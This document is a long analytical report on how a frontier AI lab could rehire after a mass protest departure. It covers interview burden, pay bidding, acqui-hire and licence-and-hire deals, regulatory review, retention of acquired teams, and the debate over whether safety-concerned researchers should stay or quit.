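If each hire takes *h* hours of interviews and a team loses a share *f* of its members, each remaining member must spend *h* × *f*/(1 − *f*) hours on interviews to replace everyone who left. The table is again based on assumptions of 50 hours per hire (five for each of ten candidates) and a limit of five hours of interviews per person per week.

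| Share of the team that leaves | Interview hours per remaining person | Weeks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 1 |
| 50% | 50 | 10 |
| 80% | 200 | 40 |
| 90% | 450 | 90 |

The interviewing burden on the remaining researchers grows much faster than the share who leave. A lab that loses half of its researchers could interview enough candidates in ten weeks if the losses were spread evenly across teams, but they won't be. If 16 of the 20 engineers who run its largest training jobs leave, the four who remain need 40 weeks to choose replacements while also keeping those jobs running.

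New hires can help with interviews, but only after several months. The four engineers can make one hire every two and a half weeks. If each newcomer starts two months after being chosen and is ready to judge candidates three months after that, the first would begin interviewing in the sixth month. By then the team would have chosen about ten of the 16. The newcomers' help would reduce the total from 40 weeks to about 34.

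The 50 hours could also be too few. If half of the people who would normally accept an offer refuse because of the departure, the lab needs 100 hours per hire and every figure in the table doubles. The lab has also lost referrals from the people who left, and those candidates might have needed less checking.

Researchers had little time to spare even before anyone left. Wilmers and colleagues found that people's attention had become the limit on what Anthropic's AI agents could produce. By August 2026, the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour of human work. Even non-technical staff would need half the week to read everything their agents wrote. Someone who takes over a departed colleague's projects also has to supervise that colleague's agents, and interviewing candidates takes time away from that work.

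Managers can reduce the interviewing load by borrowing interviewers from neighbouring teams, paying retired or academic experts to assess candidates, and rehiring former employees whose work they already know. Interviewing five candidates for each post instead of ten would also halve the hours. That may be sensible when hiring experimenters, since the lab can move or dismiss someone who turns out badly. It is riskier when hiring people who choose research directions, because a bad hire can waste months of other people's work before anyone notices.

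## What can a lab buy with more money?

A lab with enough money can hire a few dozen leading researchers in about ten weeks. It can also bring in a small team within days by making a deal with a start-up. Neither method comes close to filling 500 posts, because few people qualify for the hardest ones and rivals can afford to match most offers.

### How an offer is built

An offer to a researcher usually combines a salary, a signing bonus and shares. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported annual pay of $305,000 to $581,000 for research scientists at Meta, and noted that shares and bonuses can double or triple what AI staff earn. The signing bonus is cash, and an employee who leaves within a year or two often has to repay it.

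Most of a large offer is in shares, which the employee comes to own gradually on a vesting schedule. A common schedule lasts four years and begins with a one-year cliff, so someone who leaves in the first year gets no shares.

Suppose a lab offers $40 million over four years, made up of $500,000 a year in salary, a $2 million signing bonus and $36 million in shares. A researcher who stays for exactly one year receives $11.5 million. One who leaves after eleven months, and has to repay the bonus, keeps less than $500,000.

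Press reports of the largest offers are hard to compare because some figures cover one year and others six, and some assume that the employee earns every possible bonus and the share price rises steeply.

### Why bidding raises prices more than numbers

Suppose 100 people in the world can run the largest training jobs and labs have 150 jobs for them. Higher pay can't produce another 50 such people this year. The labs outbid one another until some stop bidding, and the same 100 people end up with much higher pay.

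The elasticity of supply, *e*, measures how strongly the number of available workers responds to pay. If *e* is constant and pay rises by a factor of *k*, the number of workers rises by a factor of *k*<sup>*e*</sup>. With an illustrative elasticity of 0.1, doubling everyone's pay brings in only about 7% more people.

A single lab can still draw people from its rivals by paying more. The middle estimate assumes that 20% of experienced people are open to a move, which gives the lab about 1,000 people to choose from. If very generous pay raised that share to 30%, the lab could choose from about 1,500. But the advantage lasts only until rivals raise their own pay.

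Pay in China has risen as this predicts. *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article in the Chinese technology outlet 智能涌现, quotes a recruiter who thinks only about 200 people in the country can lead large-scale pre-training. A researcher told the outlet that ordinary AI researchers now expect at least 2 million yuan a year (about $300,000), up from 1 million the year before. The number of people who can do the work probably didn't double in that time.

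In *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, 宁 (2026) argues that the most extreme pay offers reflect what a company would lose if a rival hired the person, which can be far more than the person would produce. In this account, the premium lasts only while the job is a bottleneck. After a mass departure, everyone in the industry would know which jobs were the lab's bottlenecks, so candidates for them could ask for even more than usual.

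High offers to newcomers also raise the pay of the people already there. If the lab pays each of 200 newcomers $1 million a year more than it pays each of its 500 remaining researchers, those 500 will soon find out. Raising their pay to match costs $500 million a year, on top of the extra $200 million for the newcomers.

### Meta's recruiting campaign

Meta's hiring campaign in 2025 was the clearest test of what money can do. Its new Llama 4 models had disappointed developers that spring, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set out to build a new research group by hiring from rivals. He emailed researchers personally and took soup to an OpenAI employee whom Meta was recruiting, according to IT之家's *硅谷AI抢人大战，光砸钱已经不够用了* (2026). OpenAI later began delivering soup to its own candidates.

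Meta made its highest offers to a small group. Siegler, in *Meta's 'Godfather' Offer*, quotes WIRED's report that packages reached $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year. At least ten OpenAI employees received such offers. Ruoming Pang, who led work on foundation models at Apple, joined Meta for a package that Fortune put at more than $200 million.

The companies disagreed about what Meta was offering. Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke of signing bonuses of $100 million. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* recounts that Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that some new hires had been offered $100 million, but as total compensation. Lucas Beyer, one of three OpenAI researchers in Zurich who moved to Meta, denied getting a $100 million signing bonus, The Decoder reported. Altman had a reason to exaggerate, since a smaller offer might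 insult employees who had heard of $100 million bonuses. Anthropic's co-founder Ben Mann confirmed that large offers were real and called them cheap compared with the value a researcher can create.

In mid-June Altman said that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted Meta's offers. But on 27 June Meta signed four more OpenAI researchers, including Jiahui Yu, who had led the perception team, according to Fortune (2025). TBPN Digest (2025) reported that Meta had recruited about 20 senior researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic by the end of the month.

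The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down Meta's offer of about $125 million over four years, then accepted after the company doubled it.

Others refused altogether. Fortune (2025) reported in June that Deedy Das of Menlo Ventures said several researchers had rejected more than $10 million a year from Meta to work at OpenAI or Anthropic. Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic, so Das had an interest in saying this. Mann said colleagues who turned Meta down thought they could do more for humanity's future at Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, refused to sell Meta his new company, Safe Superintelligence. Meta instead hired the company's chief executive, Daniel Gross.

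Other employers have found that money may not be enough. Cursor, which makes programming tools, meets daily to discuss how to win over the candidates it most wants, and once bought one of them an unusual stringed instrument. Persuasion can take a long time. According to 智能涌现, the founder of the Chinese company ByteDance spent eight months recruiting Wu Yonghui to lead its AI research.

Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, received the largest reported offer. His start-up was founded mainly by former OpenAI staff. In August 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had offered him a package worth up to $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta disputed this description, saying that the value of any package depended on its share price. Tulloch turned the offer down but joined Meta that October, and left after about eleven months.

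The terms Tulloch finally accepted are not public. If Meta had agreed to pay $1.5 billion in equal instalments over six years, Tulloch would have earned about 15% of it, or $230 million, in eleven months. The true amount was probably much lower, because the $1.5 billion depended on top bonuses and a sharp rise in the share price. Vesting limited Meta's loss when Tulloch left but did not prevent the departure.

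Meta paused its hiring in late August 2025, after the new group had taken on more than 50 researchers and engineers in about ten weeks, or roughly five a week. At that rate, the lab in the example could fill its 100 hardest posts in 20 weeks but would need almost two years to fill all 500. It could hire experimenters faster than Meta hired stars, but Meta was the only company making offers on this scale, and a lab in trouble might have to compete with others making similar offers.

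The group at the centre of the campaign was only a small part of Meta's research staff. Meta had bid the most for researchers, but 宁 cites figures from the data provider People in AI showing that it hired 778 research scientists in one year and lost 785. Some of those losses were probably dismissals, as Meta cut several hundred AI jobs in October 2025.

### Counter-offers and the pull of shares

Rivals responded quickly. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a June 2025 memo that the company would recalibrate its pay. That August, The Verge reported that OpenAI was giving about 1,000 research and engineering staff special bonuses, paid over two years. The most sought-after researchers were to get several million dollars each.

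Labs have also changed vesting to attract recruits. OpenAI shortened its vesting cliff from a year to six months and then abolished it in December 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal, so new employees began earning shares immediately. This makes an offer safer for a candidate who worries about dismissal or a change of strategy, but it also means employees lose less equity by leaving early. Curi lists favourable vesting schedules among the benefits that elite researchers now receive.

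The lab in the example may get better value from paying its remaining researchers to stay than from hiring replacements. Suppose paying each of the 500 who remain a $2 million bonus reduces monthly departures from 3% to 1%. Over a year, about 57 would leave instead of 153. The bonuses would cost $1 billion, or about $10 million for each of the 96 people kept. That is expensive, but these people already know the lab's systems, and nobody has to interview or teach them.

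Shares that have risen in value can give people an even stronger reason to stay. Suppose an Anthropic researcher received $1 million of shares in March 2025, when investors valued the company at $61.5 billion, to vest over four years. IBTimes UK's *Who Is Noam Shazeer?* gave a reported valuation of $965 billion in June 2026. At that price the grant would be worth nearly $16 million, ignoring any dilution from new shares. In December 2026, more than half of it would still be unvested, so a rival would have to offer about $9 million just to replace what the researcher would lose by leaving.

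Going public weakens this hold, because employees can sell their shares freely, usually after a waiting period of up to six months. But it also makes new offers more attractive, because candidates know what the shares are worth and can sell them. OpenAI, like Anthropic, filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026.

A lab worth nearly $1 trillion can't promise new hires the gains its early employees made, because a tenfold rise would require the lab to be worth nearly $10 trillion. A start-up can more plausibly offer a chance at such gains. If a mass departure halves the lab's share price, the remaining employees' unvested shares also lose half their value, so rivals can hire them more cheaply just when the lab most needs to keep them.

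### What 200 researchers would cost

Suppose the lab in the example wants 200 experienced researchers and spends $30 billion a year on computing. The $30 billion is assumed, but plausible for a large lab. IBTimes UK reported that OpenAI needed about $207 billion of new capital through 2030 to meet its computing commitments. The table compares three packages.

| Yearly package per researcher | Cost of 200 researchers | Share of the computing bill |
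|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $0.4 billion | 1% |
| $10 million | $2 billion | 7% |
| $75 million (Meta's highest offers, averaged over four years) | $15 billion | 50% |

At $10 million each, the researchers are expensive, but the lab can afford them. If half of its research staff have left and this wastes a quarter of its computing, the lab loses about $625 million a month. The 200 researchers would cost $2 billion in their first year, which the lab would recover if they ended that waste a little over three months sooner. Raising the pay of the 500 remaining researchers to $10 million as well would bring the total to $7 billion a year, or 23% of the computing bill.

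A lab can pay most of this in shares. For a company worth $965 billion, issuing $2 billion of new shares dilutes existing shareholders by about 0.2%.

The largest technology companies could easily outbid a lab for the same 200 people. 宁 puts the planned 2026 capital spending of the four largest cloud companies at over $700 billion, or about $175 billion each on average. That money goes on data centres and chips that last for years, so it isn't directly comparable with a yearly pay bill, but $2 billion is only about 1% of that average.

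### How to hire a whole team

A lab can hire researchers who already work together through an acqui-hire, in which it buys a start-up mainly to employ its people. The lab reviews the start-up's accounts, contracts and technology, agrees a price with the board and shareholders, and offers new contracts to the staff it wants to keep, often with shares that vest over three or four years. If the price is high enough, both companies must notify US antitrust authorities and wait before completing the purchase. Once the deal closes, the employees join the lab, which also takes on the start-up's debts, customers and lawsuits.

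In a licence-and-hire deal, a lab licenses a company's technology and hires some of its staff without buying the company. Lawyers and regulators often call this a "reverse acquihire" or an acquihire, as in WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026).

1. The lab agrees terms with the founders and picks the employees it wants.
2. It pays the start-up for a licence to its technology, usually a non-exclusive one, so the start-up can still use the technology and license it to others.
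3. The start-up promises not to sue over the loss of its staff, and uses much of the fee to pay its investors.
4. The founders and chosen employees resign and join the lab. The start-up continues under new managers with whoever is left.

Because the lab doesn't buy the company, the parties usually conclude that they don't have to notify anyone in advance. Shareholders don't have to transfer shares, and the employer consents to the departures, so non-competes don't delay them. Once everyone has signed, the team can start work within days.

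Google's deal with Windsurf, a maker of programming tools, shows how fast a lab with enough money can hire a team. OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, but its exclusive right to negotiate ran out in July 2025. Google announced its own deal the same day, paying about $2.4 billion for a licence and hiring the two founders and about 40 others. Three days later another AI company, Cognition, bought the rest of Windsurf.

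The next table compares this deal with others. The price and staff figures for Inflection and Adept come partly from American Action Forum, a think tank, and the price for Character.AI comes from eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal*. Most of the other figures are approximate and come from press reports.

| Deal | Price | People who moved | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
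| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | $650 million | Nearly all of about 70 staff | Founders joined on the day of the announcement |
| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | $330 million | Founders and about two thirds of staff | Hires announced with the deal |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Two founders and about 30 staff | Hires announced with the deal |
| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | $14.3 billion for a 49% stake | Alexandr Wang and some of his team | Wang in post within three weeks |
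| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Two founders and about 40 staff | Hires announced with the deal |
| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $17–20 billion | Founder, other executives and most staff | Hires announced with the deal |
| Google and Hume AI, January 2026 | Not public | Chief executive and about seven engineers | Hires announced with the deal |
| SpaceX and Cursor, 2026 | About $60 billion | The whole company | On completion of the purchase |

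These prices covered more than people. Microsoft's $650 million included $620 million for a licence to Inflection's models and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Meta got a large stake in Scale AI, which supplies data for training models. Groq designs chips, and Cursor had a popular product. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gives the price for Groq as $17 billion, while Warren and Blumenthal (2026), two American senators who wrote to Nvidia about the deal, give it as $20 billion.

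Dividing each deal's price by the number of people hired gives a rough upper limit on the cost per person. That limit is about $9 million at Inflection, $60 million at Windsurf and $90 million at Character.AI. At those prices, filling the example lab's 100 hardest posts would cost between $0.9 billion and $9 billion, not including the new hires' pay.

The larger problem is that the teams are small. The research teams at Inflection, Character.AI and Windsurf had about 30 to 70 people each, so a lab would need 8 to 17 such deals to fill 500 posts. There may not be enough start-ups whose staff have trained large models. Some of their founders, like Sutskever, will refuse to sell at any price, and many left a frontier lab because they no longer wanted to work at one.

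A team purchase is much better suited to a critical group. If only four of the 20 engineers who run the largest training jobs remain, they need about 34 weeks to choose 16 replacements one by one. A start-up that had trained its own large model could supply 16 people who already know how to work together, and the four could judge the team by its model instead of assessing each member. *Organizational Mismatch* (Kim, 2020), a study of start-up purchases, similarly points out that a buyer that takes the whole team need not work out which member deserves credit for the results. The buyer may also get some weak members.

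Licence-and-hire deals can leave other employees with little. 宁 warns that ordinary employees' stock options may become worthless when the leaders go. This became a public grievance after the Windsurf deal, though Cognition's purchase then gave the remaining employees a share in the proceeds. Start-up staff who know of such cases may resist the next deal or ask for protection in advance, which would make deals slower and more expensive.

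### Do bought teams stay?

Employees who join a company through an acquisition leave much faster than people who applied for their jobs. Kim studied this using American census records that link workers to employers. The sample covered 3,700 acquisitions of high-tech start-ups between 1990 and 2011, with 230,000 acquired workers and 1.6 million regular hires. Kim matched each acquired worker to regular hires of similar age, sex and earnings who had joined the same buyer in the same year.

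By the year after the purchase, 34% of the acquired workers had left, compared with 12% of the regular hires. The gap narrowed later, probably because the acquired workers who disliked their new employer had already left. If the lab bought a team of 40 and lost 34% of it, about 14 people would leave by the following year.

Kim's explanation is that acquired workers never chose the buyer. To test this, Kim measured how entrepreneurial each company was by the share of its former employees who had left for young firms. Acquired workers were more likely to leave when their start-up was more entrepreneurial than the buyer by this measure, but the same mismatch made no difference among regular hires, who had known what they were joining. Higher earners left at higher rates, which is a problem for a lab that buys a team to get its top people.

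The records don't show who resigned and who was dismissed, so some of the gap may reflect buyers cutting staff they didn't want. Kim tried to limit this problem by excluding anyone who stayed for less than two quarters. Kim also found that acquired workers who left were about as likely to become unemployed as other leavers. If dismissals explained most of the gap, the acquired workers would probably have had higher unemployment. The data also end long before the competition for AI researchers began, and these researchers can find another job more easily than almost anyone.

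*Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, the published version of the study, reports that acquired workers were more likely to stay if they had been at the start-up for a long time, if its founders stayed, or if the buyer kept it as a separate unit. A lab with an urgent vacancy can try to keep the founders, but it can't easily keep the team separate because it needs them to work on its own training runs.

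People who move in a licence-and-hire deal have more choice than Kim's acquired workers, since each signs a new contract with the buyer. They may therefore stay about as long as regular hires. But founders, who have the most choice, can still leave.

The best-known example is Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and left Google in 2021 to co-found the chatbot company Character.AI. In August 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that required Shazeer to return. Shazeer then co-led Google's Gemini models, but 22 months after the deal, on 17 June 2026, OpenAI told its staff that Shazeer was joining, according to *Star Google AI Researcher Shazeer Joins OpenAI* (Woo and Efrati, 2026).

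OpenAI's patience was part of the reason Noam Shazeer joined. *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (Moyo, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that he had wanted to work with Shazeer since OpenAI began and that it had taken ten years. 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* argues that Google's dependence on advertising frustrated Shazeer, but this is the outlet's interpretation. Shazeer publicly called the decision difficult and praised the team at Google. Google also lost other leading researchers that year.

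Google's purchase may still have been worthwhile, since it brought 22 months of Shazeer's work on Gemini, about 30 other people and a licence. That could be enough time for a lab in an emergency to rebuild a team around the person it hired, but the lab could not count on such a hire as a permanent replacement.

### Would regulators slow an emergency purchase?

In the United States, a lab that bought a start-up outright would probably have to wait before completing the deal. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the authorities of purchases worth more than about $134 million (the 2026 threshold) and then usually wait 30 days. If the authorities ask for more information, the review can last many months.

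Licence-and-hire deals have mostly avoided this step, and American officials want to know whether companies structure them to do so. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in January 2026 that the agency was "beginning to look very closely at how these things work" and might issue guidance. The American law firm Mintz (2026) thought it was unclear whether formal action would follow. In June, Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the FTC had become better at spotting such deals before they closed.

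The Justice Department has gone further in one case, opening an investigation into Nvidia's deal with Groq shortly after the companies announced it and formally asking Nvidia for information, according to Reuters. The department could seek fines or, in principle, try to undo the deal, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*. The press reported the investigation in September 2026, about nine months after it began. By then, Groq's leaders had long since moved to Nvidia.

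Stricter rules are possible. American senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) urged both agencies to review these deals as they would a merger. An article from NAAG, the association of American state attorneys general, examines whether existing merger law could cover them. If officials decided that it does and required advance notice, a licence-and-hire deal would take at least a month longer. That is still shorter than most of the other delays in hiring an experienced researcher.

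Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team counted as a merger it could review, then cleared the deal almost six months after the team had moved. British law doesn't generally require companies to notify the authority of a merger in advance, so a lab could hire a team before any review. The authority can order a buyer to keep a purchased business separate while it investigates, which would defeat the purpose of an emergency hire, but it is less likely to do so for a small start-up with no important product.

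China has been much more forceful, ordering Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, which had moved from China to Singapore (The Information, *Why Google Star AI Researcher Joined OpenAI, New OpenClaw Competitor*, June 2026). A lab that bought a similar team could lose it months later, after giving its members access to confidential research. A lab making an emergency purchase would do better to look for a start-up whose founders, staff and technology have no close ties to China.

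## Would researchers join a lab whose staff had left in protest?

Many researchers would probably still join a frontier lab after much of its staff had left in protest, because plenty of those who think the work is dangerous do it anyway. But the people who refused would probably include a large share of the senior researchers the lab most needed. The evidence is indirect, because no frontier lab has yet lost most of its researchers in a protest.

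### The replaceability argument

Researchers who consider quitting in protest often hear that it would change nothing, because the lab would hire someone else to continue the work, and that person might care less about safety. This replaceability argument has four premises.

1. A qualified successor exists and is willing to take the post.
2. The successor arrives soon.
3. The successor does the job nearly as well.
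4. The successor doesn't give up equally important work to take it.

Suppose a departed researcher's post is empty for *d* months and the successor then does a share *q* of the departed researcher's work. Over *H* months, the lab loses *d* + (1 − *q*)(*H* − *d*) months of that work. The table applies this to the example lab over two years. The waits come from the earlier estimates of hiring speed, but the successors' output is an assumption. The table leaves out the time newcomers need to learn the job.

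| Who leaves | Average wait | Successor's output | Work lost over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One experimenter | 2.3 months | 95% | 14% |
| 16 of the 20 engineers who run the largest training jobs | 6 months | 80% | 40% |
| Half of the lab's researchers | 4.5 months | 70% | 43% |

The argument that departing researchers can be replaced is fairly strong for one experimenter. It is much weaker for a critical team, because the few remaining members would have to choose all the replacements, and for half a lab, because the lab would have to accept weaker candidates. If 500 people each decide to stay because they are replaceable, each may be right as long as the other 499 stay, but they would not be replaceable if they all left together.

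The fourth premise matters most to people who want to slow the whole industry. Hiring from a rival leaves the rival with a vacancy, so the industry recovers only if someone comes in from outside. In a basic supply and demand model, one person's exit reduces the number of people employed by an estimated *n*/(*e* + *n*), where *e* is the elasticity of supply and *n* measures how strongly labs cut posts when pay rises.

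If the supply elasticity is 0.1, as in the earlier example of scarce researchers, and *n* is 0.5, the field loses 0.83 of a person. For experimenters, whose numbers respond more to pay, a supply elasticity of 2 would reduce the loss to 0.2. These values are illustrative, and labs that hardly cared what they paid would bid high enough to replace more of the loss. Still, the scarcity that makes some researchers so expensive also makes them hard to replace when they quit the field.

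### The case for leaving

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, worked in pre-training, one of the scarcer specialties. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and was leaving the industry. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. According to Nolan, he said that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were racing on the theory that no rival would be as responsible, which is the replaceability argument applied to a whole company.

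Coxon left Anthropic after four months, even though none of his shares there would vest for another two, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still had shares in OpenAI, however. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later.

Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argued that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety.

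Yoshua Bengio addressed his letter of 8 October to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He granted that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he rejected the claims that America must get ahead of China, or one company ahead of another, because he thought none of them was ready to build such systems safely.

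Bengio also wanted to recruit. He founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. He said LawZero lacked time and people. If it gains a researcher it couldn't otherwise have hired, that benefit remains even if the lab the researcher left fills the vacancy the next day.

Two other arguments for leaving hold even if the lab replaces the researcher perfectly. The moral argument, which Mowshowitz (2026) makes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, is that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason not to stop. The other argument is that leaving can publicize a warning, which hiring a successor doesn't undo. Mowshowitz argues that quitting while raising the alarm works, and Axios reported that Coxon's post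 had more than 115 million views by the day after he resigned.

### The case for staying

*Against SURA*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), is the best-known recent case for staying. It opposes "stop unilaterally, raise awareness" (SURA), the position that safety-minded employees must quit, whatever their job. Alexander would prefer a global pause. If governments don't agree on one, he wants the leading companies to be those that take the danger seriously, so that they could stop just short of superintelligence and spend their lead on making it safe. That requires those companies to have good alignment teams (the researchers who try to make AI systems do what people intend), and an exodus of worried staff would empty those teams.

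A broader version of the argument covers people who build models as well as those who work on safety. Colleagues' beliefs tend to converge, so a lab with many engineers worried about safety will take more care. Managers may also find it harder to dismiss a warning from an engineer who trains models than from someone whose whole job is safety.

Critics reply that newcomers have little influence over a company under strong commercial pressure, and that much of labs' safety work helps sell the next model. They also see a tension in treating a researcher as easy to replace when building models but hard to replace when making them safe. Both can be true of someone with ordinary skills and unusual convictions, but only if few other candidates for the job share those convictions.

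Many people seem to be waiting to join a lab. Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, had heard of people applying to safety fellowships mainly as a fast track into one. This is hearsay, but if it is typical, a lab could replace a departing safety researcher with another who cares just as much, and the departure would reduce safety less than Alexander fears. The lab could hardly do that if the whole team left.

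Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, attacks a different assumption in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He argues that Alexander's plan amounts to a crude race for dominance, since both rest on the belief that "we are the good guys". If staff at every leading lab believe this about their own employer, the belief can't justify all of them in speeding up.

The two sides therefore disagree about more than how fast a lab can hire. Those who want researchers to stay assume the lab can replace their skills but not their caution. Those who want them to leave assume either that the lab can't fully replace their skills or that leaving does enough good in other ways.

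### What worried researchers have done so far

The largest sample of opinion inside the labs is "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A copy of the list saved that evening had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026). Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330 and Google 191. Willison gave the total as 1,324 in early August.

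Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces an estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed the letter by the first evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind lab. These percentages are based on LinkedIn employee counts, which are probably too high. LinkedIn showed 5,567 people at Anthropic in July, more than the company reported two months later. If Anthropic had about 4,300 employees, its 546 signatories were 13% of them. If all the signatories had been researchers, and a third of employees did research, they would have made up 38% of its research staff. The true share was lower, because recruiters and salespeople signed too.

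Signing the statement did not commit anyone to leaving. The statement did not ask any company to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that many signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Coxon resigned six weeks after signing, but Dario Amodei also signed and still runs Anthropic.

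After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with the warning and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. Neither resigned. Coxon told Time that colleagues stayed out of a kind of fatalism, having accepted that the race would happen and that they could only make their own work as safe as possible.

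Concern has continued to spread without a mass departure. According to an Axios report of 24 November 2026, which was based on more than two dozen sources and summarised in Michael Parekh's newsletter, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most capable internal models were safe to release, and some were debating whether to train new ones at all.

If people with these beliefs stay, others who share them would probably join. Joe Carlsmith, whose name is also on the July statement, left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where he had worked on AI risk, and joined Anthropic in November 2025. He announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) that he would help design the character of the company's Claude models. But joining takes more conviction than staying, because an employee has friends at the lab and unvested shares, while a candidate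 can ignore the recruiter's message.

Examples of people who refused every lab on principle are harder to find. Bharat Chandar and Frazier chose universities over the labs, but they did so to protect academic expertise rather than in protest. Friends and colleagues of theirs had given up academic posts. Most of the researchers known to have turned down Meta in 2025 preferred another frontier lab. Their choices show that a company's reputation affects whom it can hire, but they don't show that people would give up frontier research.

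The best evidence would be the number of applications and accepted offers since September 2026, but the labs don't appear to have published these figures. Anthropic's headcount of 5,300 on 30 September is too early to show whether Coxon's warning put recruits off. A recruit from a nearby rival takes about ten weeks to start, so almost everyone in that total had applied before he resigned. The first people his warning could have deterred would have started in mid-November.

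### Researchers' bargaining power

Labs behave as if losing their researchers would hurt them. Curi reported in October 2026 that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had criticised. Employees also said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. The company had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. One OpenAI investor thought AI chief executives had to put safety first and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers.

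OpenAI said instead that the progress of its own technology ultimately drove its policy. Political pressure and a run of safety incidents also gave executives reason to change course. Labs will tolerate only so much, and OpenAI fired three employees that week for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

Even so, managers who thought they could easily replace their top researchers would have had less reason to make concessions. Researchers also lose this power when they leave, because they can no longer threaten to resign. Once 500 have gone, those who remain are harder to replace than before, so a lab trying to recover might have to promise them policy changes as well as bonuses.

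### Who would still apply

A mass protest could deter candidates who share the leavers' concerns, so that the lab hires mostly people who don't. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 experienced people open to a move share those concerns. After the protest, half of them refuse to work for the lab, and so do a tenth of the other 600. The lab can still choose from 740 people, but only 27% of them share the concerns, down from 40%. If the people who refuse do so only after getting an offer, each hire takes about 68 hours of interviews instead of 50.

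The change inside the lab would be larger. Suppose 600 of its 1,000 researchers were concerned before the protest, and all 500 who left came from that group. If the lab filled all 500 posts from the smaller pool, about 235 of its 1,000 researchers would be concerned. The lab would be back to full size, but its staff would be much less likely to object to its plans, as people who argue for staying fear. It would also be less vulnerable to another protest.

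Refusals would probably be most common for the posts that are hardest to fill. If Marks is right that concern rises with seniority, candidates who could choose research directions are more likely to refuse than those who would run experiments. They also risk little by refusing, since other employers want them. Early-career experimenters have more to gain from joining a lab with hundreds of vacancies, including faster promotion.

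Some concerned candidates might see the departures as a reason to apply. The lab would need them more after losing most of its safety staff, and by Alexander's reasoning, a good alignment researcher could do more there than at a lab with a full safety team. But they would have to believe that managers who had just failed to satisfy 500 people would listen to them.

### A protest against one company or the whole industry

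A protest against one company is especially bad for its recruitment, because candidates who agree with the leavers can do the same work for a rival and so lose little by refusing. But the company can also end such a protest by changing its policy or its leaders, as OpenAI did in November 2023 when nearly all its staff threatened to leave over the dismissal of Sam Altman.

The protests of 2026 have mostly been about the industry as a whole. Coxon criticised both of his employers, and Benton wrote that the problem was not one particular company. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly resigned within about a week of one another in February. A candidate persuaded by such a protest has no reason to prefer a rival lab, so the protest would put any single lab at less of a disadvantage in hiring. But people who quit the industry also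 leave the pool from which every lab hires.

A single lab can do little to win back researchers who left over the race itself. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" accepted that no company could realistically slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). These researchers might return only after an agreement among companies or governments, which would take far longer than a change in one company's policy.

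Researchers face a similar coordination problem. An Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable wrote in a LessWrong discussion, *safety researchers should take public stance*, that they would probably quit if large fractions of staff at other labs felt the same way, but doubted that those staff did. Open letters can change such beliefs. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed one to show where they stood when the US government pressed AI companies over military uses earlier in 2026. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, they feared that officials were setting the companies against one another.

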